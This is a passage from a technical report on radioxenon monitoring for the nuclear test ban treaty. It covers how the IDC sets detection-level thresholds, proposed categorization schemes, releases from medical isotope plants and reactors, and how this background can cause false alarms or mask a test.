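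Postelt's algorithm required at least 0.87 millilitres of xenon, the amount in 10 cubic metres of air, which is the network's minimum sample. It accepted an MDC of up to 5 mBq/m³ for xenon-133, five times the network's requirement, and added a limit of 10 mBq/m³ for xenon-135. Of 25,726 spectra, 4,883, or 19 per cent, failed at least one condition. In the IDC's reviewed results, only about 1 per cent of samples have no level. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because Postelt's algorithm worked on spectra that no analyst had corrected, and its extra condition for xenon-135 excluded many of them.

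### The threshold between Level B and Level C

The IDC calculates a separate threshold for each isotope at each station, using up to 365 days of earlier samples. Gheddou, Kalinowski and colleagues (2017), in *Updated Worldwide Background of CTBT-Relevant Xenon Isotopes*, give the formula:

threshold = median + 3 × (Q3 − Q1)

The median is the middle value when the earlier concentrations are sorted from lowest to highest. A quarter of the values lie below the lower quartile, Q1, and a quarter lie above the upper quartile, Q3. The difference Q3 − Q1 measures how much the concentration normally varies.

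The example below uses invented xenon-133 concentrations in mBq/m³. Each station has nine values, which represent a year of samples and include measurements too small to count as detections.

| | Quiet station | Station near an isotope plant |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier samples | 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.20, 0.24, 0.40 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 1.0, 1.5, 2.4, 3.6, 8.0, 25 |
| Q1 (third value) | 0.10 | 0.6 |
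| Median (fifth value) | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| Q3 (seventh value) | 0.20 | 3.6 |
| Threshold | 0.15 + 3 × 0.10 = 0.45 | 1.5 + 3 × 3.0 = 10.5 |
| Level of a new sample with 2 mBq/m³ | C | B |

A concentration of 2 mBq/m³ is more than four times the threshold at the quiet station but less than a fifth of the threshold at the one near the plant. If xenon from an explosion arrives on a day when the background equals the median, it has to add more than 0.3 mBq/m³ to produce a Level C sample at the quiet station, and more than 9 mBq/m³, 30 times as much, at the station near the plant.

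A few extreme values hardly affect quartiles, so one accident or explosion does not prevent the IDC from noticing the next. If the highest sample near the plant had contained 2,500 mBq/m³ instead of 25, the threshold would still be 10.5.

If concentrations followed the bell curve of random noise, the threshold would lie about four standard deviations above the average, and about one sample in 40,000 would exceed it. Real xenon records have a long tail of high values and exceed it far more often. The decision threshold is much lower, so at a station that receives no xenon, a false detection caused by noise will nearly always be Level B.

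### How a plant changes the threshold

A steady release would do little harm. If a plant added exactly 2 mBq/m³ to every sample at the quiet station, the median would rise to 2.15 and the threshold to 2.45, but the spread would stay the same. On a median day, an explosion would still need to add only a little over 0.3 mBq/m³ to exceed the threshold. A plume that comes and goes with the wind does more harm because it increases the spread, which the formula multiplies by three.

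The effect also depends on how often the plume arrives. If a plume of 5 mBq/m³ reaches the quiet station in two of the nine samples, replacing the two highest values, the quartiles do not change, the threshold remains 0.45, and both plume samples exceed it. If the plume arrives in three samples, Q3 rises to 5 and the threshold to nearly 15. The next plume is then Level B, and so is almost anything an explosion might add. With this formula, a plant produces many Level C results if it affects somewhat less than a quarter of the samples, but can produce hardly any if it affects somewhat more.

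Ely, Cooper and colleagues (2013) describe the same difficulty in real data in *Advanced Spectral Analysis for Radioxenon Project*. They worked at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which develops analysis software for the US National Data Center. Because isotope production may be periodic and the weather does not always carry the plume to the station, high concentrations may be normal for the station over a year and still look like isolated events. At one station where they attributed the xenon to the Chalk River isotope plant in Canada, about 5 per cent of the year's xenon-133 values were too high to fit on their histogram.

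The threshold also reacts slowly to change because it is based on the previous 365 days. Chalk River stopped producing medical isotopes around the beginning of November 2016, and xenon concentrations at the stations in Charlottesville and St. John's fell. If nearly every earlier sample contained the plume, Q3 would remain at the old level until samples from before the closure made up less than a quarter of the history, which takes about nine months. During that time, xenon from an explosion would still have to exceed the old threshold, even though the air is cleaner. When a new plant opens, its plumes can produce Level C results for about three months before they raise Q3.

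A shorter history would adapt faster but would contain fewer samples. Postelt suggests using the past 90 days, or the past 45 days plus a similar period from the year before to allow for the seasons. The IDC uses the long history to set the level and supplies 30-day statistics alongside it. The choice matters when radioxenon stays high, because a long enough episode raises the threshold for later samples. *Unusual high-level radioxenon detection episodes at several locations* (2025), a CTBTO conference abstract, reports extended periods of high radioxenon at Takasaki in Japan and Wake Island in the Pacific.

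### How often Level C occurs

Gheddou, Kalinowski and colleagues counted more than 50,000 reviewed spectra from the 25 systems certified by 2017. About 52 per cent were Level A, 44 per cent Level B and 4 per cent Level C. The Level C share ranged from 0 to 15 per cent across regions, and each station's results depended strongly on whether its region had civil nuclear facilities.

A later count by Gheddou and Kalinowski (2019), in *Trends in worldwide background of CTBT-relevant xenon isotopes based on IMS data*, covers more than 80,000 spectra from September 2012 to August 2018. The proportions barely changed, with 52 per cent at Level A, 43 per cent at Level B, 4 per cent at Level C and 1 per cent without a level. Gheddou and Kalinowski report about one Level C sample a day, which they call a considerable number for verification, though the rate calculated from their totals is slightly higher,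 at about three every two days.

The number of Level C samples will grow with the network. At one sample a day each, 40 stations produce 14,600 samples a year, and 4 per cent of those, or 584, would be Level C. The newest systems produce four samples a day, so a network of 40 such systems would yield about 2,300 Level C samples a year at the same rate. The rate might also change, since shorter samples capture brief peaks better.

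### Unusual does not mean suspicious

Level C means that the concentration was high for the station. It gives no direct information about the source. Because nuclear tests are rare, most Level C samples must come from civil facilities. Gheddou and Kalinowski warn that an explosion could also be mistaken for a civil release, because its xenon may reach a station at a concentration no higher than that of xenon from an isotope plant.

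Detections in April 2013, more than 50 days after North Korea's third test, show both the value and the limits of the levels. In *Characterization of CTBT-Relevant Radioxenon Detections at IMS Stations*, Liu, Kalinowski and colleagues examined three consecutive Level C samples from Takasaki and two from Ussuriysk in eastern Russia, whose xenon may have come from the test. At Takasaki, the ratio of xenon-131m to xenon-133 was within the range of the station's daily samples, so it would not have picked out the three samples. But the concentrations of both isotopes were outside the usual background, so a scheme based on amounts drew attention to them.

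Liu and colleagues also found Level B samples from Takasaki whose isotope ratios fitted the same decay curve as the three Level C samples. Weather modelling linked some of these Level B samples to the same possible source region, so they may have come from the same release. A government that looked only at Level C would have missed them. Other Level B samples from those weeks did not match, so including every Level B sample would have added unrelated xenon to the case.

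Ely and colleagues accept the scheme as a logical first step for removing most of the harmless samples, but they doubt that an analyst should close a case just because the amount is normal. One of two other ways they consider to decide what counts as abnormal is to set the limit by capacity, since a review team may be able to examine only 5 to 10 radionuclide events a day in detail. The IDC could then lower its threshold without overwhelming the team with xenon samples, although the team would also have particulate samples to examine. This limit would be based on the number of staff rather than the risk of missing a test.

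The other is to treat any isotope and concentration that a station has recorded before as normal. This would greatly reduce the number of abnormal samples, but Ely and colleagues caution that it may remove events that need a closer look. In April 2013, for example, the Takasaki station detected xenon that may have come from the North Korean test. The station had recorded far more xenon after the Fukushima reactor accident in 2011, so with no time limit on its history, the rule would have classed the 2013 detection as normal.

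### Keller's urgency levels

In *Categorization of Radioxenon*, a report written at the same laboratory for the US Department of Energy, Keller (2012) proposes levels that indicate how quickly someone should act.

| Level | Likely situation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal background | None |
| 2 | Above background | None |
| 3 | Probably not a weapon | Daily review |
| 4 | Possibly a weapon | Manual analysis within a few hours |
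| 5 | Probably a weapon | Immediate manual analysis |

A simpler version uses traffic-light colours, with green for levels 1 and 2, yellow for 3, and red for 4 and 5. Under Keller's scheme, a high concentration alone requires no response, whereas the IDC marks it as Level C. Keller's scheme would spare analysts from responding to many plumes from isotope plants if the sorting worked.

But to use the scheme, someone must already be able to estimate how likely a weapon is. Keller sets no numerical limits between the levels, and says one of the main difficulties is that xenon from isotope plants resembles xenon from explosions. The report recommends machine learning and analysing changes over time to overcome this, but does not test the five levels on station data. The labels would also be awkward for the IDC, because "probably a weapon" comes close to the judgement that the treaty reserves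 for states. A national data centre, which advises one government, could use them more freely.

### Postelt's ratio-based algorithm

Postelt tested his scheme, in which levels 1 to 3 correspond to Levels A to C and two isotope ratios can raise a sample further. A sample becomes level 4 if either xenon-133m/xenon-131m exceeds 0.3 or xenon-135/xenon-133 exceeds 5, and level 5 if both do. In principle, a sample with an ordinary amount of xenon can therefore reach level 5.

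Weak signals make ratios unreliable, so the algorithm divides a low estimate of the numerator by a high estimate of the denominator, each taken from the limits of its uncertainty, and raises the level only if the result exceeds the threshold. If the station detected only one of the two isotopes, the algorithm substitutes the minimum detectable concentration for the missing one. This keeps the ratio low when the denominator is missing, which makes a false alarm less likely, but it can make the ratio too high when the numerator is missing, because the substitute is nearly the largest amount that could have gone undetected.

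The algorithm sorted 20,843 spectra that met the quality conditions. They came from 21 stations between June 2007 and June 2010.

| Level | Spectra | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,243 | 34.8% |
| 2 | 12,173 | 58.4% |
| 3 | 1,366 | 6.6% |
| 4 | 60 | 0.29% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.005% |

An analyst reviewed the 61 spectra at levels 4 and 5 within an hour, and only one remained there, at level 4. The sorting is an impressive way to choose what to examine first, because 61 cases in three years is a tiny workload compared with the 1,366 at level 3, which analysts could still review afterwards.

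But a low number of alarms does not show that the algorithm would recognize an explosion, since an algorithm that never assigned level 4 would raise no alarms. Postelt warns that his fixed thresholds might screen out real explosions, especially if the xenon arrives days after the detonation. By then most of the xenon-135 has decayed, and level 4 depends on xenon-133m and xenon-131m, the two isotopes that stations have most trouble measuring. Ely and colleagues see some benefit in such a five-level scheme for choosing samples to review, but conclude that ratios cannot always identify the source. The IDC still uses ratios for flags, and Liu and colleagues updated the screening thresholds in 2024.

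### What follows a Level C or level 5 result

The CTBTO automatically sends a particulate level 5 sample to two laboratories, where analysis can take seven days, compared with 24 hours at the station. Longer counting can reveal weaker signals. Kalinowski and colleagues show a peak at 661.6 keV, the energy of caesium-137, that was not detected in a 24-hour count at the station but appeared in a 72-hour count at a laboratory. The IDC publishes its particulate screening results in the Standard Screened Radionuclide Event Bulletin.

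The reviewed report for a Level C xenon sample gives states the level, the ratio flags and the 30-day statistics. The IDC also does expert analyses and special studies beyond its routine reports. Each government then decides how much further to investigate.

According to its *Summary of activities in 2023*, the Belgian National Data Centre reviewed 463 particulate spectra that the IDC had flagged. It judged most of the detections irrelevant to the treaty and found no clear sign of a nuclear explosion in the rest. It also picked out six xenon samples with either an unusually high concentration or an unusual isotope ratio, and concluded that all six most likely contained xenon from civil facilities. If 4 per cent of samples were still Level C that year, the 26 certified stations would have produced at least 380 Level C samples, so the Belgian centre evidently selected samples much more strictly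 than the IDC does for Level C.

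## What medical isotope plants release and how much of it the stations measure

The few plants that make molybdenum-99 for medical use release most of the radioxenon in the air. The largest have released more xenon-133 on an average day than a small, well-contained nuclear test might leak in total.

The states that designed the network in the 1990s did not foresee this, as Achim, Generoso and colleagues (2016) point out in *Characterization of Xe-133 global atmospheric background*. Bowyer (2021), in *A Review of Global Radioxenon Background Research and Issues*, recounts that early measurements in North America and Europe, made during trials of the first instruments, kept finding xenon. Many experts had wrongly expected any radioxenon in the air to be clear evidence of a test. In the early 2000s, weather modelling pointed to power reactors and to more distant sources, which researchers guessed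 were isotope plants. A system installed in Ottawa in June 2001 frequently recorded all four isotopes, with xenon-133 many times higher than at Schauinsland. The cause was the isotope plant at Chalk River, Ontario, then the largest single source of radioxenon in the world.

### Making molybdenum-99

Molybdenum-99 decays into technetium-99m, which hospitals use to diagnose cancer, heart disease and other conditions. About 40,000 people in the United States receive a dose each day, according to Tri-Cities Business News. Technetium-99m has a half-life of only six hours, so nobody can store it or ship it far. Producers instead ship molybdenum-99, which has a half-life of 66 hours, and hospitals extract the technetium as it forms. The molybdenum also decays quickly, so the plants have to make more every week.

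Operators place small pieces of uranium, called targets, in a research reactor with a strong flow of neutrons. Fission in the targets produces molybdenum-99 along with hundreds of other nuclides. Chemists then dissolve the targets and separate the molybdenum. *Medical isotope production, research reactors and their contribution to the global xenon background* (Hoffman and Berg, 2018) gives a typical irradiation time of five to seven days. *Applications of Nuclear Physics* (2017) gives three to four days for pencil-sized targets of highly enriched uranium, followed by processing within another 24 hours.

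Targets are irradiated only briefly and handled quickly afterwards because of the half-life of molybdenum-99. In the reactor, molybdenum-99 forms at a constant rate while some of it decays, so the amount in the target approaches a maximum. After a time t, the amount is a fraction 1 − (1/2)^(t/T) of that maximum, where T is the half-life. It reaches 64 per cent after four days, 83 per cent after seven and 97 per cent after fourteen, so a second week in the reactor adds little. Once out of the reactor, the target loses 22 per cent of its remaining molybdenum-99 each day.

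Until then, most of the xenon stays trapped in the uranium. Dissolving the targets quickly frees all of it, and the plant releases whatever it does not hold back through its chimney. Chalk River dissolved its targets in acid two or three times a week and vented the gas through a dedicated stack. Because this xenon is only days old, its mixture of isotopes resembles that from a nuclear explosion. Hoffman and Berg note that later steps, such as setting the radioactive waste in cement, also release xenon.

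Keller points out that plants release radioxenon when they make iodine-131 for treating thyroid disease, as well as when they make molybdenum. Some xenon-133 also escapes from hospitals, where doctors use it to image the lungs, heart and brain.

### Releases plant by plant

Keller lists the releases of four plants in becquerels but gives no unit of time. The figures must be daily, because they then add up to about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ Bq a year. That fits an independent estimate of 1.1 to 4.5 × 10¹⁶ Bq a year for all isotope plants together, calculated from the number of technetium-99m treatments worldwide. Other estimates for Chalk River alone also exceed 10¹³ Bq a day.

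The table combines Keller's figures, published in 2012, with later ones from *Estimates of Radioxenon Released from Southern Hemisphere Medical isotope Production Facilities* (2014). That study, from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, started with two years of release data from the Australian plant and xenon-133 measurements at three monitoring stations. It then used weather modelling to calculate how much the other southern plants must have released to produce those measurements. The published values are annual, and the table shows them divided by 365.

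| Plant | Release (Bq per day) | Published | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pelindaba, South Africa | 3.3–6.8 × 10¹³ | 2014 | Station measurements and weather modelling |
| Pelindaba, South Africa | 1.3 × 10¹³ | 2012 | Earlier literature |
| Chalk River, Canada (until 2016) | 2 × 10¹³ | 2012 | Earlier literature |
| Fleurus, Belgium | 5 × 10¹² | 2012 | Earlier literature |
| Lucas Heights, Australia | 1.9 × 10¹² | 2014 | Release data from the plant |
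| Jakarta, Indonesia | 1.7–9.9 × 10¹¹ | 2014 | Station measurements and weather modelling |
| Petten, Netherlands | 5 × 10⁹ | 2012 | Earlier literature |

The two estimates for Pelindaba differ by a factor of 2.5 to 5. The higher one, 1.2 to 2.5 × 10¹⁶ Bq a year, exceeds the lower end of the estimate for the whole world. Either the true global total is well above that lower end or the weather modelling overestimates the South African plant's releases. The same method gave no useful estimate for the Argentine plant, because its releases hardly affected the three stations.

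A plant's isotope output is a poor guide to how much radioactive xenon it releases. According to Keller, the reactors at Chalk River and Petten each supplied about a third of the world's medical isotopes, but Petten's xenon releases were 4,000 times lower, mainly because its targets were dissolved in alkali instead of acid.

Releases are also uneven, which daily averages don't show. If Chalk River released an average of 2 × 10¹³ Bq a day but dissolved targets only two or three times a week, each batch released about 5 to 7 × 10¹³ Bq. *A Method for Identification and Assessment of Radioxenon Plumes* describes pulses that in some cases reach 10¹⁵ Bq within several hours. That is at least 14 times the average release from a Chalk River batch, so pulses that large are very unlikely to be typical.

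Kalinowski (2020), in *Global radioxenon emission inventory for 2014*, includes 13 isotope plants:

- Europe: Fleurus in Belgium and the company Curium, formerly Mallinckrodt
- Russia: Dimitrovgrad and Obninsk
- North America: Chalk River and Kanata in Canada, and the company Lantheus Medical Imaging
- South America: Ezeiza in Argentina
- Africa: Pelindaba in South Africa
- Asia: Chengdu in China, Islamabad in Pakistan and Jakarta in Indonesia
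- Australia: Lucas Heights

The previous best inventory included only seven of these plants, but its total was nearly the same, which suggests the other six release comparatively little. The list describes 2014, when Chalk River was still producing isotopes.

### Power reactors and research reactors

Power reactors produce far more xenon than isotope plants do, because they split far more uranium. However, the fuel stays in sealed rods, usually for more than a year, and most of the xenon decays there. Bowyer estimates that a nuclear power plant releases around 10⁹ Bq a day on average. Another common estimate, which includes occasional large releases as well as continuous ones, is 4.7 × 10⁹ Bq a day for each reactor.

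Kalinowski counts 385 power reactors operating at 174 sites in 2014. At the higher estimate, they would together release 1.8 × 10¹² Bq a day, less than a twentieth of what Keller's four isotope plants released. This is close to the ratio that Saey, Auer and colleagues (2010) calculated in *Influence on the radioxenon background during the temporary suspension of operations*, where isotope plants release about 15 times as much radioxenon as power plants. In *Monitoring of reported sudden emission rate changes of major radioxenon emitters*, Saey, Auer and colleagues (2009) had given a factor of 100 to 1,000, but they compared the isotope plants only with releases during power plant maintenance.

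An average is a poor guide to what any particular reactor releases. Operators had reported actual releases for 227 of the 385 reactors, and Kalinowski compared these with the earlier best estimates. Some reactors had released up to ten times as much as estimated, but most had released less, in some cases by a factor of 100,000. An analyst therefore needs a nearby reactor's own release data to judge whether that reactor explains a particular sample.

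Estimates for research reactors disagree even more. Kalinowski finds that all of them together release about as much as a single power plant, and that the largest emitter among them releases 3.85 × 10⁸ Bq a day. Hoffman and Berg attribute 1 to 5 per cent of Chalk River's total releases to its research reactor rather than to the processing of targets. Applied to Keller's total for the site, that share comes to 2 × 10¹¹ to 10¹² Bq a day, at least 500 times Kalinowski's figure for the largest emitter. Kalinowski may have counted the Chalk River reactor as part of the isotope plant, which would explain much of the difference.

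If Hoffman and Berg are right, a research reactor can be a serious source of radioactive xenon even when it makes no medical isotopes. After molybdenum production at Chalk River stopped, the system in Ottawa detected xenon-135 more often and in larger amounts. Xenon-135 is short-lived, so detecting it indicates recent fission, which analysts also look for after a suspected nuclear test. Research reactors run on irregular schedules and carry out varied experiments, so their releases are hard to predict without information from the operator.

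### The production stoppages of 2008 and 2009

A series of shutdowns in 2008, only some of them planned, provided a more direct test of how much of the xenon at a station comes from isotope plants, which emission figures alone do not show. The plant at Fleurus stopped production on 25 August after an unexpected release of iodine-131 and stayed closed until 2 December. The Petten reactor was out of service at the same time, with a restart planned for February 2009, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Belgium to restart medical isotope production*. Chalk River and Pelindaba also had shutdowns during these months.

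The Schauinsland station, near Freiburg, is 380 kilometres from Fleurus. In their first report, Saey and colleagues found that its average xenon-133 concentration fell from 4.8 mBq/m³ before the stoppage to 0.87 between September and November 2008. In their fuller 2010 analysis, the average fell from 4.5 ± 0.5 to 1.1 ± 0.1 mBq/m³. At Stockholm it fell from 2.0 ± 0.4 to 1.05 ± 0.15 mBq/m³.

If nothing else changed, the plants that stopped had supplied about three quarters of the xenon-133 measured at Freiburg and about half of the xenon-133 measured at Stockholm. The evidence is stronger for Freiburg, where the fall is nearly seven times its combined uncertainty, compared with a little more than twice at Stockholm. The season is unlikely to explain either fall. In simulations by Achim and colleagues, stations in the Northern Hemisphere detected xenon-133 most often in winter, so the season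 alone should have raised the autumn and winter measurements above the average of several whole years with which they were compared.

Petten released so little xenon that its shutdown can hardly have mattered at either station. Fleurus was a strong source close to Freiburg, so its shutdown probably accounts for most of the fall there. Measurements made while Fleurus was stopped also showed what Saey and colleagues describe as the normally masked contribution of power plants. About 1 mBq/m³ remained at Freiburg, several times the smallest concentration a modern system can detect.

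Isotope plants worldwide release 15 times as much radioactive xenon as power plants, but they supplied less than 15/16 of the xenon at Freiburg because the station has many reactors close by. Keller reports that xenon-133 can be detected, at a threshold of 0.3 mBq/m³, up to about 200 kilometres from power plants and 7,800 kilometres from isotope plants. Reactors therefore mainly affect stations in their own region, whereas a few large isotope plants can affect stations on other continents.

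The opposite experiment took place in Australia in the same months, when the plant at Lucas Heights, near Sydney, began test production in late November 2008. The stations at Melbourne and Darwin had detected no radioxenon before then. During eight test runs, xenon-133 at Melbourne, 700 kilometres from the plant, reached 6.2 ± 0.2 mBq/m³. This is easier to interpret than the European case because there was no earlier background and only one new source.

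### The end of isotope production at Chalk River

The closure at Chalk River should have produced a similar fall in North America. Hoffman and Berg divided the xenon-133 measurements from nine stations in the Northern Hemisphere into three groups, according to Chalk River's operating status. They allowed two weeks after each change in status for xenon to build up or disappear.

| State of the Chalk River site | Period | Samples |
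|---|---|---|
| Reactor running, isotope production active | July 2003 to October 2016, except the shutdowns below and March to August 2011 | 17,295 |
| Reactor running, no isotope production | 31 October 2016 to 18 February 2017 | 1,035 |
| Complete shutdown | 23 November to 16 December 2007; 31 May 2009 to 18 August 2010 | 473 |

(The gap in 2011 removes xenon from the Fukushima reactor accident.)

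The overall median hardly changed between the first two groups, even though the world's largest source had stopped. This seems to contradict the European experience, as well as Gheddou and Kalinowski's finding that the monthly medians at Charlottesville and St. John's fell clearly after November 2016. Several things can explain the difference.

Other producers replaced part of the lost supply, since hospitals still needed molybdenum. Hoffman and Berg compared two months of stack data from Fleurus and found total releases about 10 per cent higher in the month when Chalk River was not producing. They also report higher xenon-133 concentrations in Europe during the complete shutdowns, but this finding is weak because it depends on only 14 samples from Stockholm and six from Schauinsland. A 10 per cent increase at Fleurus would add only about 5 × 10¹¹ Bq a day, a small fraction of the 2 × 10¹³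 Bq that Chalk River no longer released. Replacement production therefore shifted some xenon releases to other regions, but the total must have fallen unless other plants increased their releases far more.

The research reactor at Chalk River also kept running. Its xenon was a small share of what the site had released, but Hoffman and Berg estimated that it was still far more than a typical power reactor releases.

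The median understates the change because it responds weakly to a plume that reaches a station in only a minority of samples. Suppose a plume raises three samples in ten far above the rest. If the plant closes, those three values fall, but the median falls only slightly, while the highest values and the average fall much more. Hoffman and Berg found that concentrations at all the North American stations varied more widely while the plant was operating. At Charlottesville and St. John's, which are often downwind of Chalk River, the plume evidently reached enough samples to raise the median too.

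Pooling the stations weakens the effect further, because the overall median combines Charlottesville and St. John's with stations in Germany, Sweden, Mongolia and the Arctic, where Chalk River had less influence. Charlottesville and St. John's supplied 32 per cent of the samples from normal operation but only 22 per cent of those from after production ended. The samples from after production ended also come from a single winter, the season with the highest background, while those from normal operation cover all seasons over 13 years.

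For these reasons the unchanged median is poor evidence that the closure had little effect. A median for half the world can stay the same even when particular stations change greatly. The change also differed between stations, and Resolute Bay in the Canadian Arctic had a higher median after production ended. Hoffman and Berg suggest that Arctic air, which mixes slowly with the air farther south, may collect xenon from many sources over a long period, but they had only 31 samples from that station after the closure.

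The Charlottesville station still detects xenon without the isotope plant. From 2020 to 2022 it detected xenon-133 in 247 of more than 2,000 samples, about 11 per cent. Nine power plants operate within 350 kilometres of the station.

### What the network records in a year

Studies of the background usually use 2014 as their baseline, because researchers have assembled unusually detailed emission data for it. That year 23 stations collected 10,662 xenon samples, and 32.4 per cent of them, about 3,450, contained xenon-133 above the decision threshold. If random noise caused false detections in 5 per cent of the samples without xenon-133, about 380 of the detections would be spurious, and a little under 30 per cent of all samples would truly contain xenon-133.

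This is lower than the share of samples at Level B or C, which was about 47 per cent in Gheddou and Kalinowski's count for 2012 to 2018. The larger figure includes samples in which a station detected any of the four isotopes, so there were more chances for both real and false detections.

Few stations have detection rates close to the network-wide percentage. The systems on Easter Island and Tristan da Cunha, both more than 3,500 kilometres from known industrial sources, may go a year or longer without detecting xenon-133. Schauinsland detects radioxenon in 40 to 66 per cent of samples. Gheddou and Kalinowski link the highest concentrations to stations that are often downwind of an isotope plant. Fleurus affects Schauinsland and Stockholm, and Lucas Heights affects Darwin and New Zealand's Chatham Islands. Takasaki in Japan detects xenon mainly from power reactors. The air is clean at stations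 in Cameroon, Tahiti and Panama.

Detections also come in groups. Between 2020 and 2022, Takasaki detected xenon-133 in 531 samples, a quarter of all its samples. Only 103 of these detections were isolated, and the rest were in runs of two or more consecutive samples. At Charlottesville, 85 of the 247 detections were isolated. A run of detections is not necessarily unusual, because a plume often takes longer than 12 hours to pass and a second may arrive before the first has gone. Runs of more than five samples are rare at both stations and may justify a closer look at their source.

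The background also changes over longer periods. Bowyer describes weekly changes from the production cycle, seasonal changes from the winds, and slower changes as demand grows and plants open or close. Molybdenum production increased by about 1.5 per cent a year between 2015 and 2018. At that rate it would take almost half a century to double, so opening or closing one large plant affects a nearby station's measurements much more than the growth in demand does.

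### How well emission inventories explain the measurements

Achim and colleagues combined an inventory of xenon-133 releases with weather data to simulate concentrations in the air for 2013 and 2014. The simulated annual averages ranged from 0.01 mBq/m³ in the cleanest places to more than 5 mBq/m³ near major sources. They agreed with the measurements at most stations, which indicates that the inventory included the main sources. In the same simulations, the most affected stations, in Europe and North America, could detect xenon-133 every day.

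The simulations also show that the xenon at most stations comes from several sources at once (Generoso, 2017, *Seasonal Variability of Xe-133 Atmospheric Background*). This makes a high reading hard to explain, because a plant identified upwind may account for only part of the concentration.

*Setting the baseline for estimated background observations at IMS systems* (Gueibe, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2017) extended the comparison to all four isotopes and to individual samples throughout 2014. For most systems, the estimated xenon-133 concentrations were of the same order of magnitude as the detections. The estimates also agreed with most samples in which the stations detected nothing.

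These results are weaker than they may appear. An estimate of the right order of magnitude can be wrong by a factor of several, which is often at least as large as the difference between an ordinary sample and an unusual one. The success with non-detections is also partly due to how common they are. About two-thirds of the samples in 2014 had no detectable xenon-133, so forecasting no detection for every sample would have been right about that often, and even more often for the rarer isotopes.

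In a comparison for Takasaki in 2019, the model matched how often concentrations exceeded 0.35 mBq/m³ and came close to the measured 95th percentile, but it predicted too many values below 0.25 mBq/m³, near the detection limit. This agreement is enough to estimate how often high concentrations occur. It does not show that the model predicts the right concentration on the right day, which an analyst needs to explain a particular sample.

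An average can also be correct when the estimates for individual sources are far off. In the 2014 inventory, the total for power reactors changed only slightly, although the estimates for individual sites changed by up to five orders of magnitude. A few strong sources make up most of the total, so errors in the estimates for weak sources hardly affect it. But near a weak source, such an error can determine whether a calculated plume is detectable.

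Kalinowski (2023), in *Updated global radioxenon emission inventory from all types of nuclear facilities*, notes that a facility's release can vary by several orders of magnitude from one year to the next. Most inventories still use one typical figure for each facility. For 2014, detailed stack data on release timing exist for only three of the strong isotope plants: Lucas Heights, Chalk River and Fleurus. For the others, the inventory gives an annual total. Spreading that total evenly over the year may give a good average at a distant station, but it cannot show on which day before a detection the plant released a pulse.

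The updated inventory also includes the first estimates for plants that reprocess spent nuclear fuel and for spallation sources, which produce neutrons by firing a particle beam at a heavy metal. The list of source types was therefore still growing almost a decade after the baseline year. Bowyer adds that not all isotope production sites are well documented and that some important known sites have no published average release.

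### False alarms and masked signals

The amounts of xenon that isotope plants and nuclear tests release overlap enough that plant xenon can both cause false alarms and mask a test. Bowyer puts releases from underground explosions at less than 10⁹ Bq to 10¹⁵ Bq, and releases from isotope plants at 10⁹ to 10¹³ Bq a day.

If 0.1 per cent of the xenon-133 from a 1,000-tonne explosion escapes after three days, the release is about 10¹³ Bq, half of what Chalk River released on an average day. With a dilution factor of 10¹⁶, in the middle of the range that Auer and colleagues gave, the plume would reach the nearest station at a concentration of 1 mBq/m³. Any current system could easily detect this in clean air.

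Such a plume would stand out at Takasaki. *Assessment of the announced North Korean nuclear test* (De Meutter, Camps and colleagues, 2017) gives the station's median xenon-133 concentration in 2015 as 0.151 mBq/m³ and its 95th percentile as 0.547 mBq/m³. But the concentration exceeded 1 mBq/m³ six times that year, and nobody could link any of those events to a North Korean test. Treating each one as a possible test would have meant investigating six false alarms in a year at one station.

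Before the 2008 stoppage, the average at Schauinsland was 4.5 mBq/m³, so an extra 1 mBq/m³ would have gone unnoticed on most days. During the stoppage, the same increase would have nearly doubled the average. The detector was equally sensitive in both periods, but the same nuclear test would have been much easier to notice during the stoppage. On Easter Island, an extra 0.2 mBq/m³ would be remarkable.

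How much sensitivity a station loses depends on how analysts choose which samples to examine. If they examine only samples above the 95th percentile, the threshold at Takasaki in 2015 rises from the detection limit of about 0.2 mBq/m³ to 0.547 mBq/m³. On a day with median background, a nuclear test would have to add about 0.4 mBq/m³ to exceed that threshold. This is twice the detection limit, so the test would have to release about twice as much xenon under the same weather conditions. Near an isotope plant that releases a lot of xenon, the factor can be far greater.

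Knowing exactly what a plant had released would recover only part of the loss because, as Bowyer points out, the measurement at the station would be uncertain even with a perfect weather model. If a SAUNA II system measures 4.5 mBq/m³ of xenon-133, about 900 of the decays during the counting period would emit the main gamma ray together with a beta particle. Random variation in that number is about 30, equivalent to 0.15 mBq/m³. The stable xenon measurement adds an uncertainty of 10 to 15 per cent, or 0.45 to 0.7 mBq/m³. A test plume of 0.3 mBq/m³ would be too small to distinguish from these uncertainties, even if the analyst knew precisely how much the plant had contributed.

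Comparing isotopes is also harder when a sample contains xenon from more than one source. The extra xenon-133 or xenon-131m changes the ratios, which can lead to either kind of error.

How much this matters for the network depends on the size of test that states want to detect. The network's designers planned for a release equivalent to 1,000 tonnes of fission in the atmosphere, and the present network substantially meets or exceeds the sensitivity needed for it. A release equivalent to one tonne would contain roughly as much xenon as the example above. Simulations give about a 45 per cent chance of detecting xenon-133 from a release of that size, and about 75 per cent for barium-140 and iodine-131, which stations collect on particle filters.

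The chance of detection is lower for xenon (45 per cent) than for barium and iodine (75 per cent) because only half of the radionuclide stations are to measure xenon when the treaty enters into force, and because particle filters have much lower detection limits. The difference therefore does not measure the effect of isotope plants. The higher chance for barium and iodine also does not help if a test releases no particles. Isotope plants cause problems after detection, when an analyst has to decide whether a small amount of xenon is worth investigating.

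A plant's location therefore matters as much as its size, because a strong source interferes little with monitoring if its plume rarely reaches a station. Bowyer is particularly concerned about new sources around the Korean peninsula, where even a modest plant could add xenon to the air that stations monitor for signs of North Korean tests.

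## What isotope ratios can and cannot tell apart

The xenon concentration at a station depends on how much the source released and how much the air diluted it, so a large release far away can look the same as a small one nearby. Dilution reduces all four isotopes by the same factor, so it doesn't change the ratio of any two. The ratio therefore still reflects the source, altered only by decay on the way. It depends mainly on how long fission lasted, which is less than a second in an explosion, about a week in an isotope target and more than a year in power reactor fuel.

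### How irradiation time changes the ratio

Most of the xenon forms after fission, when iodine decays. Iodine-133 has a half-life of 20.8 hours and decays to xenon-133. Iodine-131 has a half-life of 8.02 days, and a small fraction of its decays produce xenon-131m. In a reactor at constant power, each isotope builds up until it decays as fast as it forms. Xenon-133 reaches 90 per cent of its maximum within three weeks, but xenon-131m takes about two months, because both it and its parent decay slowly.

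After an irradiation of length T, the xenon activity is a fraction F of its maximum:

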